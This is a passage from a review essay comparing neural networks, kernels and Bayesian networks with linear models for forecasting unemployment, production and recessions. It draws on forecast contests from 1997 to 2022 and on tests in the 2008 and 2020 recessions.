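The forecast horizon explains much of the disagreement. Chi and colleagues publish losses only for forecasts one month ahead. The two studies agree on the one task for which both give numbers, forecasting unemployment at that horizon. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues also found almost no gain from nonlinearity there, as their kernel ridge regression and linear ridge regression had practically the same RMSE.

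The two studies disagree about forecasts a year ahead, even though both predict the change in the unemployment rate over the next twelve months. One finds that a kernel lowers the RMSE by 12% relative to ridge, and the other finds almost identical forecasts with and without nonlinearity.

Charts are weak evidence on this point, however. The autoregression's RMSE for this target was about one percentage point, so the ridge and kernel forecasts had RMSEs of about 0.93 and 0.82 points. Two forecasts with those RMSEs could differ from each other by as little as 0.11 points in root mean square. If the kernel's errors were unrelated to the gap between the two forecasts, that gap would be about $\sqrt{0.93^2-0.82^2} = 0.44$ points. Either gap would be easy to overlook on a chart that also has to fit the jump in unemployment of about ten points in 2020. The two forecasts' charts could therefore look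 alike even if the kernel's RMSE were 12% lower than ridge's, and only the losses could rule out such a gain.

The choice of nonlinear method probably matters too. In the appendix of Goulet Coulombe and colleagues, networks improved forecasts of real activity by less than kernels and forests did, which is consistent with this. But boosted trees also gained less there, so networks were not the only method with smaller gains. Chi and colleagues allowed at most 8 units per layer, against 32 in that appendix. A wider network might have found something that theirs missed, but this is conjecture.

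The loss function could be responsible, because the mean is sensitive to extreme outcomes and a model trained on squared errors might use its nonlinearity mostly to fit them. Chi and colleagues show that the loss affects stability. After the pandemic began, forecasts estimated with squared errors became erratic, while those based on the pinball loss stayed plausible. However, that comparison is not between linear and nonlinear models.

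The support vector regressions offer a better test, because they use a loss that grows in proportion to large errors, much as the pinball loss does. The evidence from them is split. For unemployment a year ahead, the kernel's lead over the linear version shrinks from 12% with squared errors to 2% with this loss, but for industrial production it stays at about 8%. Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues (2022) also report, in the summary of the journal version (*How is machine learning useful for macroeconomic forecasting? (replication data)*), that nonlinearities help with density forecasts, which predict a whole distribution. This counts against the idea that the gains are confined to forecasts of the mean.

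The one-month results do not support another possible explanation, that the gains exist only under stress and disappear in an average over 25 years. The linear model predicted the 95th percentile, which reflects the risk of a sharp rise in unemployment, as well as the network did. In the other study, the kernel did much worse than ridge in recessions at the same horizon. The explanation remains possible at longer horizons, because Chi and colleagues do not report separate results for periods of high uncertainty or tight credit. Their test sample also includes the pandemic, whereas the other study's ends in 2017. Their later starting date probably does not explain the difference in results, because the effect of nonlinearity was larger in the last 20 years of the other study's test sample than in the sample as a whole.

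The studies also use different inputs, which may matter more than either suggests. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues gave their models up to twelve lags of the target. When forecasting unemployment a year ahead, a kernel using only those lags was 12% more accurate than a ridge regression using the same lags, a lead as large as the kernel's in the models with factors. The network of Chi and colleagues has 130 inputs, one for each series, so it does not get a history of unemployment and may have lacked the information in which the useful nonlinearity lies. This could be tested by adding the lags to their network, forecasting a year ahead and comparing the losses with $\alpha$ free and with $\alpha$ fixed at 1.

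## Earlier forecast contests, 1997 to 2022

Most of the older evidence on neural networks comes from forecast contests, in which researchers run several complete models over the same historical period and compare their errors. Linear models did better in most contests in the 1990s and 2000s. From 2017 on, studies of deep and Bayesian networks reported gains, although some of these studies compared the networks with weak linear models.

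### A network that was free to be linear

By the early 1990s, neural networks had done well in several other fields, and economists hoped they would also work in economics. In *A Model Selection Approach to Real-Time Macroeconomic Forecasting*, published in a journal in 1997, Swanson and White (1995) tested them on nine quarterly US series, including output, consumption, unemployment and industrial production. To imitate a forecaster's situation, they collected the first published figure for every quarter from 1960 to 1993 and used no revised data as inputs. They forecast the 45 quarters from mid-1982 to mid-1993, one quarter and one year ahead, re-estimating the models each quarter on a rolling window of at most 76 quarters.

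Their network has a linear part and up to five logistic hidden units. The candidate inputs are five lags each of the target and two other series, so the full network would have 101 parameters, more than the number of quarters in the window. Swanson and White therefore built it up step by step, using the Schwarz information criterion:

$$SIC = \log s^2 + \frac{p \log n}{n}$$

Here $s^2$ is the variance of the residuals, $p$ the number of parameters and $n$ the length of the window. The procedure adds linear predictors one at a time for as long as the criterion falls. It then fixes their coefficients and tries to add hidden units in the same way. With 76 quarters, each added parameter has to reduce the residual variance by 5.5% to lower the criterion. A hidden unit with a single input needs at least two parameters, so it has to reduce the variance by about 11%.

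The competing linear model used the same candidate predictors and the same selection procedure, except that the procedure stopped before adding hidden units. This makes the comparison close to ideal. The selection criterion protects both models against overfitting in the same way, although it limits the number of coefficients instead of shrinking them.

The procedure selected a hidden unit for only about 2% of the one-quarter forecasts and 15% of the one-year forecasts. In all other cases the network was identical to the linear model. The table covers the main cases in which the two models differed.

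| Series and horizon | Forecasts with hidden units | Network's RMSE divided by the linear model's |
|---|---|---|
| Real output, 1 quarter | 9% | 1.20 |
| Consumption, 1 quarter | 7% | 1.02 |
| Industrial production, 1 year | 4% | 1.00 |
| Unemployment rate, 1 year | 22% | 1.04 |
| Corporate bond yield, 1 year | 47% | 0.97 |
| Net exports, 1 year | 62% | 0.94 |

Even a little flexibility can make forecasts much less accurate. For real output, only about four of the 45 forecasts used a hidden unit, yet they raised the RMSE for the whole period by 20%. In those quarters, the network's forecasts of quarterly growth must have been off by 1.6 percentage points or more, while the linear model's typical error was 0.7 points.

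An even simpler linear model, with the same predictors throughout, did better still on some important series. The network's year-ahead RMSE was 5% higher than that model's for unemployment and 30% higher for industrial production.

The network looked better at predicting whether a series would rise or fall over the next year. Swanson and White write in their summary that it had the best record for five of the nine series, but their detailed results support this for only three. For one of these, business inventories, the network was right in 31 quarters and the linear model in 30.

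In the abstract of the first version of their paper, from March 1995, Swanson and White reported that "adaptive" models, which choose their predictors again each quarter, often beat both fixed models and professional forecasters. The adaptive models included the networks. But in the 1996 revision, they credited adaptive linear models and found "little evidence that explicit nonlinearity is helpful".

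That conclusion has held up well for forecasts one quarter ahead. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues used better methods and more data, and also found almost no gain from nonlinearity at one and three months. The result for one-year forecasts is less secure, partly because the selection criterion worked poorly. The network scored best on it for every series but had the lowest squared error only for net exports, so a network tuned on held-out data might have done better.

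The study also gives reason for caution about using professional forecasters as a benchmark. One quarter ahead, the networks had a lower squared error than the median forecast in the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) for all nine series, but a forecast of no change also beat the survey for seven of them. Timing may explain part of this, because survey participants answer around the middle of a quarter, whereas the models used the first official figures for that whole quarter.

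### Larger contests, same winner

Swanson and White's nine series were a small sample and may have been unrepresentative. James Stock and Mark Watson addressed this problem in 1999 with *A Comparison of Linear and Nonlinear Univariate Models*, which applied 49 methods to 215 monthly US series from 1959 to 1996, at three forecast horizons. The methods were autoregressions, exponential smoothing, neural networks and smooth-transition models, and all of them used only past values of the series being forecast.

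The best single method was an autoregression with a unit-root pretest. Some series, such as the price level, wander without returning to a fixed average, while others, such as the unemployment rate, tend to come back. The pretest checks whether the data are consistent with wandering. If they are, the forecaster models the changes in the series instead of its level. The choice matters for long forecasts because a model in levels pulls them back towards the series' old average.

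A survey chapter in *A Companion to Theoretical Econometrics* reports that this autoregression also beat a range of networks and smooth-transition models, on average, in forecasts six months ahead. The autoregression was usually significantly more accurate than no-change forecasts and exponential smoothing. Many of the series were therefore predictable, and simple linear models captured much of that predictability.

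Stock and Watson did not include ridge regression or the lasso, but their comparison was fair in one respect, because the linear and nonlinear models had the same inputs and a criterion limited the number of lags in the autoregression. They also found that combining the autoregression's forecasts with those from other methods improved on the autoregression alone, so the other forecasts contained information that the autoregression's lacked.

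Their study helped make the autoregression the standard benchmark, which it remains. The kernel method of Goulet Coulombe and colleagues clearly beat ridge regression a year ahead using past unemployment alone, which weakens the belief that nothing nonlinear can be found in a single series.

In 2004, Heravi, Osborn and Birchenhall compared neural networks with linear models in forecasting monthly industrial production in important sectors of the German, French and British economies. Statistical tests suggested that most of the series were nonlinear, but the linear models generally had lower RMSEs at horizons of up to a year. The networks were better at predicting the direction of change. The linear models were conventional time-series models without a ridge or lasso penalty.

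The two results are compatible. Suppose that production falls by 0.2%. A linear model that predicts a rise of 0.2% gets the direction wrong but misses by 0.4 percentage points. A network that predicts a fall of 1.5% gets the direction right but misses by 1.3 points. A forecaster who cares about turning points might prefer the network, while one who plans a budget would prefer the linear model. The study is also an early sign that detecting nonlinearity in past data is much easier than using it to improve a forecast. Its result on direction remains largely untested because the later studies of deep and Bayesian networks discussed below scored the size of errors or the quality of whole distributions.

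In 2008 Massimiliano Marcellino compared 55 model specifications for forecasting US GDP growth and inflation. They included autoregressions with different lag lengths and trends, autoregressions whose coefficients change over time, smooth-transition models and neural networks. He used simulated resampling to judge whether the differences could be due to chance, a sensible precaution when comparing so many models. He concluded that carefully specified linear models are hard to beat, though more complicated models did better in some cases.

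Careful specification matters because an autoregression with too many lags, or one estimated in levels when the series is nonstationary, can lose to a network for reasons unrelated to nonlinearity. Marcellino's models, like Stock and Watson's, used only each series' own past values, and they included no penalised regression. By 2008 the common view was that networks had been tried in macroeconomics and had failed, although nobody had yet tested them properly on a hundred or more predictors.

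### Deep learning and the unemployment rate

That view began to change after deep networks transformed image recognition and translation. In *Macroeconomic Indicator Forecasting with Deep Neural Networks*, Cook and Smalter Hall (2017) used four architectures from those fields to forecast the US unemployment rate up to a year ahead.

The fully connected network has stacks of ordinary hidden layers and adds each stack's inputs back to its output. The convolutional network slides short filters along the past data to detect shapes such as an upturn. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes the months in order and carries a memory forward from one to the next. The encoder-decoder uses one LSTM to condense the past and another to extend the forecast step by step, using its own earlier predictions.

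All four used only the previous 36 monthly unemployment rates and their first and second differences. The training data ran from 1963 to 1996, and the test began in 1997. Cook and Smalter Hall trained each network 30 times from different random starting weights. The table gives the mean absolute error in hundredths of a percentage point, averaged over the 30 runs for the networks.

| Months ahead | Encoder-decoder | Fully connected | LSTM | Convolutional | Autoregression | SPF median |
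|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4 | 7.6 | 10.4 | 13.4 | 11.7 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 18.4 | 25.3 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 32.8 | 23.1 |
| 6 | 30.5 | 44.1 | 47.3 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 35.7 |
| 9 | 46.1 | 63.8 | 74.8 | 80.4 | 65.8 | 50.3 |
| 12 | 62.0 | 87.0 | 101.7 | 111.6 | 90.7 | 63.0 |

The encoder-decoder had the smallest errors at every horizon. At three months, its errors were 44% smaller than the autoregression's and 20% smaller than the survey's. At twelve months, they were 32% and 2% smaller. Its forecasts also responded sooner than the survey's to the recession that began at the end of 2007.

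This looked like a breakthrough at the time. ThinkAdvisor's *Want a Recession Forecast?* (2018) called this and similar work highly encouraging and asked why academic economists were paying so little attention. In *Machine Learning Approaches to Macroeconomic Forecasting*, Smalter Hall (2018) then modeled the same unemployment rate using a method that could draw on large amounts of data.

Cook and Smalter Hall presented their approach as robust to the choice of architecture, but the LSTM and the convolutional network were less accurate than a plain autoregression at nine and twelve months. A forecaster in 1997 would have had to pick the encoder-decoder in advance, and the validation data would have been a poor guide because they consisted of every tenth month of the training period. Neighbouring months share 35 of their 36 past unemployment rates, so a network could do well on this validation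 sample largely by memorising the adjacent training months.

Cook and Smalter Hall also used few benchmarks. They did not include a ridge regression on the same 36 lags, and they took the autoregression's errors from the survey's documentation instead of estimating that model on their training data. Differences in sample or data vintage may therefore account for part of the gap. They used the latest revised unemployment figures and considered the effect negligible because revisions averaged only 0.09 percentage points. But the encoder-decoder's error for the current quarter was 0.04 points, less than half the average revision, so the comparison at that horizon means little.

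The pattern across horizons also raises doubts about whether nonlinearity explains the gains. The encoder-decoder's largest percentage gains over the autoregression came at zero and three months, where controlled experiments have since found almost no benefit from nonlinearity. Its step-by-step forecasting or the differences in data seem more likely to explain those gains. A nonlinear gain is more believable at twelve months, because Goulet Coulombe and colleagues also found one when they applied their kernel method to the history of unemployment.

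### Bayesian networks: how the priors work

A different approach begins with the shortage of data. Hauzenberger, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Enhanced Bayesian Neural Networks for Macroeconomics and Finance*, designed a network whose size and activation functions come out of the estimation itself, so that the forecaster does not have to search over them. The model is

$$y_t = x_t'\gamma + \sum_{q=1}^{Q}\beta_q\, h_q(x_t'\kappa_q + \zeta_q) + e_t, \qquad e_t \sim N(0,\sigma_t^2)$$

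The first term is an ordinary linear regression, and the sum is a network with one hidden layer. With 120 predictors and 120 hidden units, the model has 14,760 coefficients, and the first training sample covers about 480 months.

A Bayesian forecaster starts with a prior, a probability distribution for each coefficient before seeing the data, and combines it with the data to obtain a posterior distribution. If the prior for every weight $w$ is normal with mean zero and variance $v$, the most probable weights minimise

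$$\sum_t e_t^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{v}\sum_j w_j^2$$

for a constant error variance $\sigma^2$. This is the ridge penalty with $\lambda = \sigma^2/v$. A narrower prior is a stronger penalty.

Hauzenberger and colleagues want something more selective than ridge, which would shrink useful and useless weights alike. For the linear coefficients and the weights going into each hidden unit they use the horseshoe prior:

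$$w_j \sim N(0,\; g^2 l_j^2), \qquad g,\, l_j \sim C^{+}(0,1)$$

The global scale $g$ shrinks all the weights of one unit towards zero together. The local scale $l_j$ applies to a single weight and can offset that shrinkage. $C^{+}$ is the half-Cauchy distribution, which often produces values close to zero and sometimes very large ones.

Suppose the data alone would put a weight at $b$ with a standard error of 0.1, and $g = 0.1$. The estimate is then $b\,l_j^2/(l_j^2+1)$. A local scale of 0.1 leaves 1% of $b$, a scale of 1 leaves half, and a scale of 10 leaves 99%. The half-Cauchy puts a probability of about 6% on scales below 0.1 and the same on scales above 10, so the prior allows a weight to shrink almost to zero or stay almost unchanged, depending on the data.

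The next step limits the number of hidden units. The output weight of unit $q$ has the prior

$$\beta_q \sim N\!\left(0,\; \frac{1}{\rho_1\rho_2\cdots\rho_q}\right)$$

where the $\rho$'s are positive random factors. If each factor is about 2, the prior variance halves from one unit to the next. It is about a thousandth for the tenth unit and a millionth for the twentieth. Later units therefore contribute only if the data strongly support them.

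The algorithm also chooses each unit's activation function from four candidates with equal prior probability: ReLU, leaky ReLU, the logistic function and tanh. For each candidate, it computes how well the unit would explain what the rest of the model leaves unexplained. It then draws one candidate at random, giving those that fit better a higher probability. If the sum of squared errors, measured in units of the error variance, is 476 with the logistic function, 480 with tanh and 484 with each of the other two, the probabilities are about 85% for the logistic function, 12% for tanh and 1.5% for each of the others. Repeating the draw many times averages over the candidates in proportion to their probabilities.

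Finally, the error variance $\sigma_t^2$ changes over time, with its logarithm following an autoregression (stochastic volatility). The model can then widen its forecast distribution in a crisis without having to adjust the predicted mean to fit a few extreme months.

No formula gives the posterior of the whole model, so an algorithm approximates it by updating one block of unknowns at a time while keeping the others fixed. Given the hidden units, the linear coefficients and output weights come from an ordinary Bayesian linear regression. The algorithm then updates the weights inside the units, the scales, the activation functions and the volatility, and repeats the cycle. It runs 20,000 rounds and discards the first half. The forecast averages over the remaining 10,000 networks, which reduces the influence of any unusual one.

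In artificial data with 100 training observations and 30 or 60 predictors, the priors worked as intended. When the true relation was linear, the network's RMSE was within about 2% of a linear model's. When it was nonlinear, the version with a separate activation function for each unit reduced the RMSE by 6 to 28%. However, the nonlinear data came from a network with the same four activation functions, which favoured the method.

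### Bayesian networks on US data

Hauzenberger and colleagues used FRED-MD to forecast inflation, industrial production and employment one month ahead from 2000 to 2020. Unlike most earlier contests, theirs included a regularised linear model with the same 120 predictors, horseshoe prior and changing variance. The comparison with this model matters most here. The table shows the results of all three models relative to a linear factor model.

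| Target and measure | Network, one shared activation | Network, activation for each unit | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, relative RMSE | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Industrial production, relative RMSE | 0.97 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| Employment, relative RMSE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Inflation, density score | +0.09 | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| Industrial production, density score | +0.14 | +0.17 | +0.12 |
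| Employment, density score | +0.14 | +0.14 | +0.10 |

The density score is the average logarithm of the probability density that a model assigned to the actual outcome, minus the same average for the factor model. A score of 0.05 means the model assigned about 5% more density than the factor model to a typical outcome.

The network's point forecasts were essentially no better than the linear model's. Its density forecasts scored slightly better, but that lead may depend on very few months. The version with separate activation functions trailed the linear model for production and employment until the pandemic, so its whole advantage for those two series came from March to December 2020, ten of the 252 months.

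The priors left only one or two of the 120 hidden units active in most periods, and as many as four around recessions. Swanson and White's criterion had also kept their networks almost linear. Even with 25 more years of data and a far better method, the estimated nonlinearity in monthly forecasts was slight.

*Bayesian neural networks for macroeconomic analysis* (Hauzenberger, Huber and colleagues, 2024), the journal version, gives fuller results for deep networks and adds more competing models, including the lasso and the elastic net, which combines the ridge and lasso penalties. With all 120 predictors, the networks' RMSE was about 1% lower than the lasso's for inflation and 1 or 2% higher for employment. For production, it was 0.97 or 0.98, against 1.01 for the lasso. But a lasso that used only last month's production growth reached 0.91, so the extra predictors increased the networks'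 error more than any nonlinearity reduced it.

The networks did better on density scores, leading the lasso by about 0.03 for inflation, 0.07 for production and 0.2 for employment. Hauzenberger and colleagues found that most of the improvement for production and employment came from better estimates of uncertainty rather than better central forecasts. When they repeated the exercise with data ending in 2019, the networks still beat the other methods, though by a smaller margin for employment, so the published result depends less on the pandemic than the earlier one.

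The effect of the changing variance was much larger than any of these gaps. Without it, the density score of one deep network fell from +0.36 to −5.93 for employment and from +0.09 to −0.07 for inflation. A linear model can also have a changing variance. Adding hidden layers barely improved accuracy, and in the earlier version a network with three layers took about twelve times as long to estimate as a network with one.

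### How much a contest can prove

A contest can show that one complete forecasting procedure had smaller errors than another over a certain period, which is useful to someone choosing between the two. But the procedures usually differ in their inputs, tuning and data as well as in nonlinearity, so the difference in errors may have any of several causes. When a linear model wins, for example, the network may simply have been badly tuned.

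In a large contest, the best method can also win by luck. Suppose that 49 methods are equally good, and that chance alone gives each one's relative RMSE a standard deviation of 3%. If the methods' errors were unrelated, the luckiest would appear about 7% better than the average. But similar methods make similar errors. With a correlation of 0.8 between the scores, the luckiest would appear 3% better, still as large as many published gains. Such luck is easier to recognise when a study reports every method's result, as Stock and Watson did, than when it reports only the best network and a benchmark.

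Adding series gives limited extra information because the same events affect them all. If the differences in accuracy between two methods had a correlation of 0.3 across series, 215 series would contain about as much information as three or four independent ones.

Independent time periods are even scarcer. Swanson and White's 45 one-year forecasts overlap so much that they cover only about eleven separate years, with one complete recession and the last months of another. Cook and Smalter Hall's test period includes two recessions, and Hauzenberger and colleagues' includes three. The two later studies do not independently confirm each other, because both test periods include 2001 and 2008. A network that happened to suit the 2008 crisis would do well in both.

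Selective publication can bias the record in favour of new methods. If 20 teams each ran a test at the 5% significance level on a network no better than its linear rival, there would be a 64% chance of at least one significant success, and the teams without one would have little to publish. The negative results came mainly from researchers comparing existing methods, while the positive ones came from researchers introducing a network of their own. This pattern suggests bias but does not prove it, because the newer networks are better and had more data to learn from.

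Researchers could remove much of this doubt by fixing a model before the data used to score it exist. All of these contests instead used historical periods whose recessions and recoveries the researchers already knew about.

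## Two recessions as tests: 2008 and 2020

A single recession can expose a fault in a forecasting method, but it cannot establish which method is better. One forecast that production will grow a millionfold next month is enough to reveal such a fault and show that a network needs supervision. But even across two recessions, if two methods are equally good, the same one will come out ahead in both 2008 and 2020 half the time by chance.

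Choosing the test period by its outcome also biases the results. A forecaster who predicted a slump every quarter would score well in a test confined to 2008. In their study of British data, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues cite work by Lerch and co-authors on this "forecaster's dilemma" as one reason to evaluate forecasts in quiet years too.

The two recessions also test different abilities. The 2008 recession grew out of housing and credit, and data on both contained warning signs that a model could have used. The 2020 recession was caused by a virus, and no economic series from 2019 gave any sign of it. It therefore tests only how well a model projected the collapse forward once the first bad figures were available.

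### Eleven economies, 2007 to 2009

Kock and Teräsvirta (2011), in *Forecasting performance of three automated modelling techniques during the economic crisis 2007–2009*, forecast monthly industrial production and unemployment in the G7 countries, Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. The forecasts start in July 2007 and are for 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead. Each model uses only six past values of the series it forecasts, with a rolling window of 144 months.

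To avoid the usual difficulties of training, they drew the inner weights of 1,200 logistic hidden units at random and kept them fixed. Building the network then amounts to choosing among 1,206 candidate predictors (the units and the six lags) in a linear regression. Three automatic procedures made the choice:

- QuickNet repeatedly adds the candidate most correlated with what the model has not yet explained, up to ten, and then prunes the set by cross-validation.
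- The marginal bridge estimator fits the candidates one at a time under a joint penalty that sets most coefficients to zero.
- Autometrics starts from large models and removes insignificant terms, but the final model must also pass a set of diagnostic tests.

Some forecasts were so extreme that QuickNet's RMSE for industrial production one month ahead was about a million times the autoregression's. Kock and Teräsvirta attribute such forecasts to strongly correlated terms in the selected model. For example, two hidden units might have nearly the same weights and never differ by more than 0.002 in the estimation window. A regression without a penalty may give them coefficients of 500 and −500, which changes no fitted value by more than one point. If production then falls faster than it ever did in the window and the units differ by 0.1, the pair moves the forecast by 50 points. Each logistic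 unit's contribution levels off outside the data, but the level depends on its coefficient. A ridge penalty would strongly discourage such large coefficients, so this is a failure of regularisation more than of nonlinearity. A linear regression on nearly identical predictors has the same weakness.

Kock and Teräsvirta therefore filtered the forecasts. Whenever a predicted change exceeded the largest change in the estimation window, they replaced it with either the latest observed change or the autoregression's forecast. This is sensible, but it also rules out a correct forecast of a record fall.

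The table gives RMSEs relative to the autoregression, across all 11 countries, after the filter that substitutes the autoregression's forecast. The no-change forecasts are unfiltered.

| Target | Months ahead | QuickNet | Marginal bridge | Autometrics | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 1 | 1.03 | 0.99 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| Industrial production | 3 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.06 |
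| Industrial production | 6 | 1.06 | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.02 |
| Industrial production | 12 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.10 | 0.93 |
| Unemployment | 1 | 1.08 | 1.02 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| Unemployment | 3 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 1.26 |
| Unemployment | 6 | 1.02 | 0.99 | 1.06 | 1.16 |
| Unemployment | 12 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 1.03 | 1.01 |

The networks did not improve on the autoregression, and the procedure that chose the smallest networks came closest to matching it. For production a year ahead, a forecast of no change beat everything else in six of the 11 countries. Production fell and then recovered within the test period, and most of the models could not forecast the turn. Unemployment mostly kept rising, so the no-change forecast did not work as well for it.

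These networks' forecasts came from iterating a one-month model. Using a separate model for each horizon gave somewhat different results. For production three months ahead, two of the three procedures beat the autoregression by 3 or 4% under the other filter. The separate models also produced absurd forecasts.

Results for individual countries varied much more than the averages. For US unemployment, QuickNet's filtered RMSE was 23% below the autoregression's at three months and 19% below at six. A simpler version of QuickNet, which stops adding units when a test no longer detects nonlinearity, did equally well without any filtering. But neither version's lead was significant at the 5% level in a test on the ranks of the errors. In France and Germany, the autoregression beat every iterated network forecast of unemployment.

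In one-month-ahead forecasts of Japanese production, QuickNet's RMSE was 25% below the autoregression's, mostly because the autoregression made a few extreme forecasts. When Kock and Teräsvirta replaced the autoregression's own out-of-range forecasts with the latest observed change, its RMSE fell by 22%, which removed nearly all of QuickNet's lead.

The selected networks contained hardly any linear terms. QuickNet's models for production had about seven hidden units on average and almost never included a linear lag, although six were available. Swanson and White's earlier criterion, which started from a linear model, almost never added a hidden unit.

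These models used only past values of one series as inputs, so none of them could have picked up the warnings from housing and credit. The study also did not include a ridge regression on the same lags. Its results show only that, on average, a single series did not contain enough nonlinear structure to improve forecasts in a crisis.

### Recession probabilities in real time

Some forecasters predict only whether the economy will be in recession in a given month, which sounds like an easier problem. Chung (2023), in *Inside the black box*, did this with 25 US series covering output, income, jobs, housing, prices, credit and financial markets. The data start in 1967, and for each forecast date Chung used the data vintage available at the time. The test runs from November 2006 to October 2021 and contains 20 recession months, 18 from the 2008 recession and two from 2020.

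The linear rivals were a logit model, which passes a weighted sum of the predictors through the logistic function to get a probability, and a logit with a ridge penalty. The networks were a feed-forward network, an LSTM and a gated recurrent unit (GRU). A GRU processes the past 12 months in order and updates its memory $m_t$ by

$$m_t = (1-z_t)\,m_{t-1} + z_t\,\tilde m_t$$

where $\tilde m_t$ is a candidate memory that includes the new month's data. The gate $z_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and itself depends on the data. Near 0, it preserves the old memory, and near 1, it overwrites it. Chung tuned the networks on validation blocks of 128 months, long enough for each to include at least one recession, and re-estimated them every year.

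A model signals a recession when its estimated probability of one reaches 0.5. The table converts Chung's reported rates into months. Each cell shows how many of the 20 recession months the model identified, followed by how many of the roughly 160 expansion months it wrongly flagged as recession.

| Months ahead | Logit | Ridge logit | Feed-forward | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 / 20 | 17 / 17 | 18 / 14 | 18 / 6 | 18 / 7 |
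| 1 | 8 / 21 | 17 / 14 | 14 / 8 | 18 / 19 | 18 / 2 |
| 3 | 6 / 20 | 16 / 16 | 14 / 3 | 13 / 13 | 18 / 6 |
| 6 | 3 / 19 | 16 / 19 | 10 / 6 | 18 / 15 | 8 / 17 |
| 12 | 7 / 16 | 10 / 26 | 6 / 12 | 11 / 16 | 14 / 4 |

The GRU's record at one, three and twelve months is impressive. A year ahead, it identified 14 recession months with four false alarms, while the ridge logit identified ten with 26. But at six months the GRU identified only eight recession months, half as many as the ridge logit, and raised almost as many false alarms as the ridge logit did. It is hard to think of an economic reason why a network would predict recessions well at three and twelve months but not at six. Chance in training or tuning seems more likely. A forecaster in 2006 would not have known which network to trust at which horizon.

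Adding a ridge penalty to the plain logit matters as much as moving from the ridge logit to a neural network. Three months ahead, the penalty alone raised the number of identified recession months from 6 to 16. The GRU network identified two more and cut false alarms from 16 to 6.

The comparison of false alarms depends partly on the cutoff of 0.5. The models can also be compared without a cutoff, by the chance that a randomly chosen recession month gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen expansion month. The ridge logit beat all three networks on this measure at every horizon up to six months, scoring 0.93 against the GRU's 0.90 one month ahead, so it might have given fewer false alarms with a higher cutoff. But the networks' advantage is not only a matter of the cutoff, because at least one network did better at every horizon on a different measure, which puts more weight on false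 alarms among the highest probabilities. Some "false" alarms may also have been early warnings, because the models' probabilities were already high before the recession officially began in December 2007.

Chung found that the models signalled the 2008 recession but that the 2020 recession remained largely unpredictable. Several networks identified exactly 18 of the 20 recession months. A model would get that score by identifying every month of the 2008 recession and neither month of the 2020 one, so the results in effect describe only the 2008 recession. The forecasts began to swing up and down once the pandemic months entered the data.

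The labels were also a problem, because the official announcement that a recession had begun in December 2007 came a year later. Chung's real-time labels keep the economy in its last announced state, so a model re-estimated in November 2008 would have been trained on data that labeled all of 2008 as an expansion.

Chung used Shapley values to find out what drove the signals. These measure how much a prediction changes on average when one predictor's actual value replaces a randomly drawn one, over many combinations of the other predictors. Up to three months ahead, the S&P 500 share index, real GDP and housing investment mattered most. At six months and beyond, the leading predictors were the term spread (here the five-year government bond yield minus the three-month rate) and producer prices. The rankings differed somewhat between the GRU and the ridge logit, but the main predictors were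 similar. In the 1990s, Estrella and Mishkin had also found that share prices were useful at short horizons and the term spread at longer ones, using a linear index of predictors. The network therefore seems to have made better use of familiar signals, but Shapley values cannot establish that nonlinearity was the reason. Chung also cites a 2021 comparison by Puglia and Tucker, who found little difference between neural networks and probit regression, a close relative of the logit.

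A model that identifies recessions well may still forecast output poorly. The training loss for one month is $-\ln p$ if the month belongs to a recession and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it does not, where $p$ is the predicted probability. For the same $p$, the loss is therefore the same in a mild recession month as in April 2020, and a model that gives both a probability of 0.95 scores almost perfectly without predicting how many jobs will disappear. The task also avoids extrapolation, since no outcome can lie outside the range from 0 to 1. A model of employment growth has to predict a value that, in 2020, was far outside the range of the training data.

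### Britain before and during the pandemic

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues attempted this harder task with UK-MD, a large monthly dataset they built as a British counterpart to FRED-MD. They forecast 12 series, including employment, hours worked and industrial production, one to three months ahead. The test begins in 2008, when the models had about ten years of training data, and ends in 2020. The employment series stops in September of that year, so its test covers at most nine months of the pandemic.

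The comparison covered 19 models and a benchmark autoregression. The linear models included a random walk, a factor model, ridge regression, the lasso and the elastic net. The nonlinear ones were kernel ridge regression, random forests, boosted trees, several versions of the macroeconomic random forest (a linear equation whose coefficients a forest adjusts) and the network with layers of 32 and 16 units. Many methods also had a second version that added moving averages of each predictor over spans of different lengths.

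The table gives relative RMSEs, converted from the researchers' relative mean squared errors, for the test sample that stops in 2019 and the one that includes 2020. Each cell lists the figure up to 2019 first.

| Model | Employment, 1 month | Employment, 3 months | Production, 1 month | Production, 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 1.15 → 1.14 | 1.13 → 1.09 | 0.99 → 0.87 | 0.96 → 1.00 |
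| Ridge | 0.97 → 1.01 | 0.88 → 0.94 | 0.97 → 0.82 | 0.94 → 1.06 |
| Ridge, moving averages | 0.97 → 1.05 | 0.86 → 1.18 | 0.98 → 1.41 | 0.92 → 1.09 |
| Random forest, moving averages | 0.97 → 0.98 | 0.91 → 0.90 | 0.98 → 1.00 | 0.97 → 1.09 |
| Macroeconomic forest, two factors | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.98 → 1.09 | 0.97 → 1.17 | 0.98 → 0.96 |
| Neural network | 1.02 → 1.03 | 0.95 → 0.95 | 0.97 → 0.87 | 0.96 → 0.99 |

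In the sample ending in 2019, which includes the 2008 recession, ridge regression matched or beat the network in all four columns. Its errors for employment three months ahead were 8% smaller than the network's. With 2020 added, the two were equally accurate on that forecast, because ridge's ratio got worse while the network's hardly changed.

The network's largest improvement on the autoregression was for production one month ahead, where its RMSE over the whole period was 13% lower. But the random walk, kernel ridge regression and boosted trees did equally well, and ridge did better. The most likely explanation for so many different methods tying with a random walk is that the autoregression made some very bad forecasts in 2020, and almost any less extreme forecast beat it.

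Adding moving averages to the network mostly made its forecasts worse. Over the full period, they raised its relative RMSE for production two months ahead from 0.96 to 1.47.

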